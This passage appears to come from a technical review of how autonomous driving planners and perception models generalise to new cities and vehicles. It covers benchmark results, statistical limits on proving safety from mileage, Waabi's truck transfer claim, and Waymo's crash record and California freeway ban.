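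*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) measured transfer in closed-loop simulation. The planner first learned to imitate the driving in 3,200 nuPlan scenarios from Boston, then drove in 800 test scenarios from Singapore. It received the positions of nearby vehicles and the road layout directly, so camera and LiDAR errors did not affect the results. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within the nine-second scenario.

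The NOMAD method continues training the planner in a simulator built from the Singapore map, with typical speed limits and traffic density. The simulator places vehicles at random and gives each a goal, and copies of the same planner control them all. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty applies when the planner departs from the behaviour it learned from human drivers in Boston.

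| Planner | Information from Singapore | Success rate in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None | 19.5% |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | None | 42.3% |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 3,200 recorded scenarios | 55.5% |
| NOMAD, range of selected versions | Map, speed limits, traffic density | 87.3–94.3% |
| Human paths, converted to the planner's allowed movements | The test recordings | 88.3% |

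Only the first two rows are zero-shot. The Boston-trained planner failed in 57.7% of runs, but the change of city doesn't account for most of these failures, because the planner trained on Singapore drivers failed in 44.5%. Its training set was too small for imitation to work well in either city. NOMAD's improvement of about 50 points is much larger than the 13-point gap between the two imitation planners, so some of it must come from practice in closed-loop driving.

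Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tested this by giving the planner the same kind of further training in Boston. It then did better in Singapore than the original zero-shot planner but much worse than NOMAD, so the target map matters. A planner trained both on Singapore recordings and in the simulator did only modestly better than NOMAD.

Learning from the map mainly reduced how often the vehicle left the road, from 36.0% of runs to 0.9%. Runs with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and runs in which the vehicle didn't arrive in time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. In one example of the opposite transfer, the Singapore-trained planner kept left in Boston, and two of the simulated vehicles met head-on after 3.6 seconds. A change in driving side can therefore cause severe failures, even though it doesn't explain the results of Naeinian and colleagues well.

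In the main tests, the NOMAD planner also controlled every other moving vehicle, so traffic behaved much as it had in training. Human drivers in Singapore may yield or merge differently. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a map can't capture such customs, and they don't claim that the simulated success rate proves the planner is ready for the road.

### Planners from nuPlan in five new cities

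*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, because the planners train without maps or recordings from the target dataset. It uses drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco, converted to the nuPlan format. Drones record road users that a car's sensors would miss behind other vehicles, so the simulation stays complete when the planner leaves the recorded path.

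The researchers cut the recordings into 18-second episodes, with three seconds of history and 15 of driving. Because the traffic was recorded by drone rather than from a car, the planner takes over vehicles in the recorded traffic. The researchers kept only episodes in which the recorded driver avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on drivable ground and made enough progress, then checked the ones they kept by hand. This left 1,182 scenarios, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's.

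The five planners tested were trained on or tuned for nuPlan. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, and PLUTO adds rules to an imitation planner. PDM-Closed uses only rules. CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries actions in simulation and is rewarded for progress, safety and comfort. Scores are out of 100. Other road users follow their recorded tracks in every column except the last.

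| Planner | nuPlan | Five new cities | San Francisco alone | Runs with enough progress | Runs without at-fault collision | Five new cities, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 86.5 | 91.4% | 89.3% | 70.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 77.8 | 66.7% | 89.3% | 50.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 63.3% | 78.9% | 49.4 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 59.5 | 52.7% | 89.0% | 63.0 |
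| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 52.4% | 86.0% | 49.4 |
| Replay of the human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 99.8% | 100% | 71.6 |

Four planners scored within 4 points of one another on nuPlan, but their scores in the new cities range from 36.7 to 72.6. Diffusion Planner did worst in Munich, where its score of 21.5 was 76% below its nuPlan score. European traffic can't be the only cause, because both pure imitation planners also scored about 40 or less in San Francisco.

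Among the imitation planners, lack of progress was more common than the safety-critical failures that Canevaro and colleagues emphasise. A planner had to cover at least 20% of the human driver's distance to make enough progress, and PLUTO failed to do so in 47% of runs. PLUTO collided about as often as CaRL, and only Diffusion Planner collided much more often than the others.

CaRL's lead over PLUTO also depends on the traffic simulation. With reactive traffic, it fell from 36 points to 7, and PLUTO scored slightly higher than CaRL in Berlin and San Francisco. CaRL had at-fault collisions in 15.6% of reactive runs, compared with 10.7% for PLUTO. The human replay scored only 71.6 in this mode because a recorded driver can't respond to cars that no longer follow the recording, so its score is not an upper limit for the planners.

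Sindelfingen supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenarios, so it strongly affects the overall score. PLUTO scored 11.9 there without reactive traffic. If every city counts equally, PLUTO averages 46.9 and Diffusion Planner 33.1, although their overall scores are almost the same.

The researchers loosened several scoring thresholds for the new cities. A car can be up to 3 metres outside the drivable area before it counts as a violation, instead of 0.3, and the minimum time to collision is 0.5 seconds instead of 1. Under the original rules, the human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because of manoeuvres the researchers considered safe. The change is reasonable, but 3 metres is almost a full lane. Because the nuPlan and new-city columns use different rules, the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the generalisation gap. It would help to have every planner's scores under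 both sets of thresholds.

Reinforcement learning may well have helped CaRL, since its training included recovering from its own mistakes. But its rewards also resemble the benchmark's score, and it trained with both recorded and reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues recognise that the results can't separate these explanations, because the test included only one reinforcement learning planner.

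### Disturbed motion and different vehicles

The second part of *Shift & Drift* disturbs the car's acceleration and steering commands. The simplest disturbance is jitter, which is independent at every time step. At the highest level, its standard deviation is 1.5 metres per second squared for acceleration and 0.3 radians per second for the steering rate. The other disturbance, drift, changes gradually according to

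x_next = x − θ × x × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

Here x is the current disturbance, Δt the time step, σ the noise level and ε a random number with a standard deviation of 1. The value of θ is 2 per second, so a disturbance shrinks by about 63% in half a second.

| Planner | nuPlan, undisturbed | With jitter | With drift | New cities, undisturbed | With jitter | With drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 68.6 |
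| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 30.0 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 23.1 |

Drift harmed driving more than jitter did, even though its errors were typically smaller. Its long-run standard deviation is σ / √(2θ), or half of σ, while jitter's is σ. Independent errors partly cancel, but errors that persist for several steps push the car in one direction, and an open-loop test can't detect how they compound.

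Drift lowered all five planners' scores less in the new cities than on nuPlan, both in points and in percent. PlanTF, for example, lost 41.6 points on nuPlan and 10.9 in the new cities. These results are evidence against Canevaro and colleagues' conclusion that noise adds disproportionately to the difficulty of the new cities. A likely reason for the smaller losses is that the planners had already failed many of the new scenarios without noise.

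These disturbances test recovery from imperfect control, but a different vehicle produces errors that don't average out to zero. In the bicycle model described earlier, a vehicle turns at a rate of v tan δ / L, where v is its speed, δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between its axles. If a planner outputs steering angles and the new vehicle's L is twice as large, the same angle turns it half as fast at the same speed.

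A planner that outputs a path avoids this problem if the new vehicle has a suitable steering controller, but the path may not suit the vehicle. When the front wheels follow a circle of radius R, the rear wheels follow one of radius √(R² − L²), where L is the distance between the axles. If R is 12 metres, the rear wheels run 0.3 metres inside the front ones on a car with an L of 2.8 metres, and 1.6 metres inside on a bus with an L of 6 metres, which can take the bus's rear wheels over the kerb or into a cyclist.

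A path comparison would give the source vehicle and the new vehicle the same score, so a developer should test the planner in closed loop with the new vehicle's size, wheelbase, braking and steering response. Repeating the test with the source vehicle on the same streets and in the same traffic shows how much of the performance drop comes from the change of vehicle alone.

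## What a zero-shot result says about reliability

A good score in a clean zero-shot test implies that a car using the model would be safe in the new place only if four further assumptions hold. The target dataset must represent the places where the car will drive, good average performance must extend to rare situations, small model errors must mean few crashes, and results on short, selected recordings must hold for continuous driving.

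### Where the inference can break

A target dataset with thousands of frames from one city still samples only one city. Suppose a developer picks k cities at random and the system passes a test in every one. The developer can then be 95% confident that the system would fail in at most a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of all such cities. This upper limit is 95% after one city and 45% after five, and the developer needs 29 cities to get it below 10%.

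Results vary between cities even for a system that already carries passengers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same places. The robotaxis' crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small.

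Most datasets are too short to contain rare situations. A hazard that a car meets once in 10,000 hours has a 12% chance of appearing in nuPlan's 1,282 hours and a 0.004% chance of appearing in the 0.40 hours of Singapore validation data in nuScenes.

How often a model's errors cause crashes depends on how the errors cluster. Take a detector that runs ten times a second and misses pedestrians in 2% of frames. If the misses are independent, it will practically never miss the same person for a full second, since 0.02¹⁰ is about 1 in 10¹⁷. If it always misses the same 2% of people, perhaps because of their clothing, it will never detect them, however long they are in view. Recall is 98% in both cases, so a tester should also report how long the detector loses each object.

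Short clips can leave out information a planner needs, as a crash in May 2026 illustrates. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises Waymo's account from a recall filing. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Other traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. A NAVSIM scene gives the planner at most 1.5 seconds of past images. If the scene began after the officer disappeared from view, those images would contain no sign that the car should wait.

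Clip selection can also make a planner look less reliable than it is. Many datasets overrepresent difficult scenes, so a planner may fail more often per hour of clips than per hour on the road.

### How much driving a claim needs

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

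e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If a planner drove the 0.40 hours of Singapore validation data without a failure, we could therefore claim only that it fails fewer than 7.5 times per hour. One failure would raise the bound to 4.7 / T, or about 12 per hour. Even after succeeding on all 73 drives in that data, the planner could still fail in up to 4% of similar 20-second drives.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road miles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They used 2013 US figures for human drivers.

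| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event needed to match the human rate | Miles needed to show a rate 20% below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Both mileage columns use 95% confidence. The last column assumes that the vehicles are 20% safer and allows for a one-in-five chance that the test fails to detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

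At the same speed, nuPlan's 1,282 hours would cover about 32,000 miles. A planner that drove that far without a crash could still have a crash rate 49 times that of human drivers. Hardly any public driving dataset is longer, so even a perfect benchmark score can't establish a crash rate.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without some evidence that it was safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that evidence.

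Suppose a system crashes either once or ten times per million miles, and it has driven 300,000 miles without a crash. The odds that it has the lower crash rate rise by a factor of e^(−0.3) / e^(−3), or about 15. A developer who was 50% sure of the lower rate beforehand should now be 94% sure, and one who was 10% sure should now be 62% sure. The Singapore clips cover only about ten miles, which would raise the odds by a factor of 1.0001.

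A zero-shot test therefore provides evidence about reliability mainly through errors that occur often enough to count, such as missed pedestrians, since the absence of crashes adds very little. Developers have this evidence before the road test. Similarly, when a proven system moves to a new vehicle, its earlier miles still provide some evidence, but how much depends on how similar the two vehicles are.

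### Does performance at home predict performance elsewhere?

If the model that scored best on data like its training data always scored best on other datasets too, developers could choose models without a cross-dataset test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found something close to this for many image tasks. They measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and converted each score with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the normal distribution. When they plotted the converted scores against each other, the points lay close to a straight line. On satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation between models.

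The line usually lay below the one for equal accuracy. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, the researchers derived the relation

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home)

where α is the share of the useful signal that survives the move and γ is the factor by which noise grows. If α / γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy at home reaches 87.5% elsewhere, and one with 99% reaches 94.8%. The better model stays better, but cutting the home error to a fifth only cuts the error elsewhere to about two fifths.

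None of these experiments used driving data. The closest to a new camera rig was a test on wildlife photographs from cameras at new sites, where the viewing angle, lighting and background all changed. The line explained 88% of the variation for pretrained models but only 54% for models trained from scratch. On tissue images from a new hospital, there was no useful line. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images.

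A model that is more accurate on its home dataset can even be less accurate on an unseen one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of networks for tissue images and tested them after each pass through the data. Within most networks, the versions that were more accurate on the home data were less accurate on images from a new hospital. The researchers also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets. This can happen when a model learns a cue, such as the background, that helps on the home data but misleads on other data. The researchers think earlier studies missed the pattern because those studies pooled different networks and compared them after a fixed amount of training.

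Wrong labels can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation between accuracy on home data and accuracy on unfamiliar data turned negative when the training labels contained enough errors. It stayed positive when training stopped before the network had fitted those errors. Driving datasets also contain wrong labels, such as the PandaSet boxes with nothing inside them, but nobody seems to have measured whether there are enough to cause this effect.

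The driving evidence is mixed. Naeinian and colleagues give enough figures to rank their 19 pretrained planner configurations by path error in both the training city and the other city. For planners trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the rank correlation is −0.03, so the Boston ranking did not predict the Singapore ranking. Five configurations had nearly identical errors in Boston, between 0.59 and 0.63 metres, but their errors in Singapore ranged from 3.61 to 5.87 metres.

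The correlation from Singapore to Boston is 0.70. Much of that comes from failed training, since 14 of the 19 configurations had errors above 1.6 metres in Singapore and also did badly in Boston. Every figure comes from a single training run, so neither correlation is precise.

Whether a trajectory predictor keeps its lead on another dataset depends on the error measure. In Yao's results, QCNet lost its lead on Waymo in minADE₁, but in minFDE₆ it ranked first of the four models on both Argoverse 2 (0.701 metres) and Waymo (1.016 metres).

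The size of the change probably also affects whether models keep their ranking. Mapping models largely kept theirs when Lilja and colleagues moved the test to new streets in the same dataset. Planners that scored nearly the same on nuPlan scored very differently on the drone recordings from five new cities. Teney and colleagues expect this pattern because a mild change leaves most of the useful cues intact, while a severe one can make some of them misleading. It is therefore reasonable to discard weak models based on their scores on the original dataset, but those scores are a poor guide for choosing among strong models for a very different place.

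### Does a model's uncertainty warn of unfamiliar data?

A transfer failure would be less dangerous if the model became less confident on unfamiliar data, because the car could slow down or stop. *ODP-Bench* (2025) uses 29 datasets to compare ten methods for predicting a model's performance on new, unlabeled data. Some methods rely on the model's confidence, some on how much the new data differs from the training data, and others on whether several models agree.

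*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) tested such predictors on language tasks and found that they often ranked datasets unreliably, even when their estimates correlated well with accuracy. A developer using one to decide which of several cities needs more testing could pick the wrong city. Neither work studied driving.

A change of camera can also make a driving network confident and wrong. Through a longer lens, a distant car looks like an ordinary car nearby, so the image may contain nothing unusual that would lower the network's confidence. Several networks trained on the same camera rig would tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement would not rule it out.

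With LiDAR, an alarm based on how unfamiliar the points look might go off for differences that have little effect on performance. In transfers involving KITTI, the point patterns that best identified a dataset harmed performance less than differences in car size did.

A tester can evaluate a model's warnings like any other output. The tester must set the alarm threshold on source data, for example at the level that flags 5% of source frames, and keep it fixed on the target data. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 target frames contain a serious error, and the alarm flags 400 frames, including 70 of those 100. The alarm misses 30% of the errors, and it flags 37% of the good frames, so a car that braked at every alarm would be nearly unusable.

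Warnings from collision monitors are imperfect even on familiar data. The better of Xiong and colleagues' two monitors had an AP below 60 on nuScenes, the dataset the planner was trained on.

### Waabi's move to a new truck

In June 2026, the self-driving truck company Waabi announced a zero-shot transfer between two trucks. According to Waabi (2026), software that had learned to drive a Peterbilt 579 also drove a Volvo VNL Autonomous, which has different sensors, controls and dimensions. The company says it used no new recordings, simulation data or fine-tuning, and that the Volvo drove on highways and city streets without human intervention from the first mile.

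Waabi did not publish the mileage, routes, number of trips or weather, or say whether a safety driver was on board. It also did not report how the Peterbilt performed on the same roads, so outsiders can't calculate a generalisation gap. Volvo's head of autonomous trucks called the road tests an important proof point, but Trucking Dive (2026) reports that Volvo Group has invested $200 million in Waabi, so this is not an independent assessment.

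The missing figures matter because the mileage formula uses them to bound the failure rate. If the Volvo drove 1,000 miles without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on its intervention rate is one per 333 miles. Showing with the same confidence that it crashes no more often than human drivers would take 1.6 million miles without a crash.

Waabi also gave no details of the original training. If its simulations already varied the truck's size and sensor positions, the Volvo might have fallen within the range the software had learned. The test would still be zero-shot, but it would be weak evidence about vehicles outside that range. The announcement makes it plausible that Waabi can skip retraining for a similar truck, but not that it can skip validation, which most systems need again on each new vehicle, according to Trucking Dive.

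Waymo was more cautious with its own new vehicle. In July 2026, the company said its software had begun driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist in the car, to validate the system before fully driverless operation.

### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

Waymo publishes the mileage and crash figures that Waabi left out. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. That works out to about 185 actual crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone would move the 82% by less than 3 percentage points either way.

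The choice of human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty, because people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. The independent IIHS study supports Waymo's result. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower.

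Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Waymo's 270 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if nobody died, and Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries. The record is also not a zero-shot result, because Waymo prepares for each city before opening a service there.

Even this record did not cover every kind of driving. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere and said the construction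 zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), resumed the rides in July. The later recall filing lists 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. That is about one per 16,000 vehicle-days, or one every 45 years for a single car. A car that used freeways every day would encounter the problem sooner, but a small test fleet could easily miss it.

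The crash record and the ban are compatible. None of the 11 incidents led to a collision, so they did not affect the crash rate, but they still endangered construction workers. Crash rates also average over all driving, most of which involves no closed lanes. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis from June that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called the problems largely isolated. A count of such incidents per mile for each type of road would help to show whether they are.

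### What regulators and standards ask for

The California DMV barred Waymo's cars only from freeways, the setting in which they had failed, and let them keep operating on city streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that, to lift the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Regulators may therefore want evidence about specific situations, which neither a low average crash rate nor a high average score on an unseen dataset provides.

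Safety standards also start from a defined setting, the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which a system may drive. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from inadequate perception or judgement when nothing is broken. It calls for developers to search for unsafe scenarios, including ones they have not thought of. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its setting.

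A developer who moves a driving system to a new city or vehicle has to check which parts of the argument for its reliability still hold, and a zero-shot test can help by showing which parts have weakened. For example, if a detector stays accurate on cars but starts missing cyclists with the new sensors, the developer knows to test cyclist detection next. The developer still needs closed-loop tests and supervised driving to show that the whole vehicle works in the new setting.

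Waymo enters new cities in stages. In July 2026 it announced driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for its employees. It also says its software passes a formal safety review before it drives on public roads.

Outsiders can't check most other companies in the same way. US federal rules require them to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Its researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox but couldn't turn these counts into crash rates.

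### Is zero-shot the right standard when local data is available?

A developer can usually record some driving in a new city before launching there. Since tuning on ten labelled scenes closed most of the gap for one LiDAR detector, a zero-shot score may greatly underestimate how well the system that carries passengers will perform. Judging developers by that score alone would also penalise them for using local information that makes a car safer, such as a map.

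Naeinian and colleagues defend the zero-shot standard by arguing that collecting and labeling data for every possible location is too expensive. This argument is weak for a robotaxi company that opens one city at a time, but much stronger for a carmaker whose customers drive wherever they like.

A better argument for zero-shot tests is that local data goes out of date. Roadworks move, and weather can transform a familiar street. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which recordings from dry weeks would not have prepared them for. Its cars also entered closed lanes around San Francisco, a region it knows well. Even with local tuning, every car will sometimes meet conditions that its developer never recorded.

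Yao and colleagues want tests on unfamiliar data to count as much as tests on familiar data. For a launch decision, however, the most relevant score is the tuned system's score on local recordings held out of the tuning. The zero-shot score measures how well the model performs when conditions differ from its training data. A developer can cover both by reporting results with no local data, after tuning on ten labelled local scenes, and after tuning on several hundred, using the same held-out local drives each time. If the score on rare and dangerous cases barely rises as local data is added, more local recording of the same kind is unlikely to fix them.
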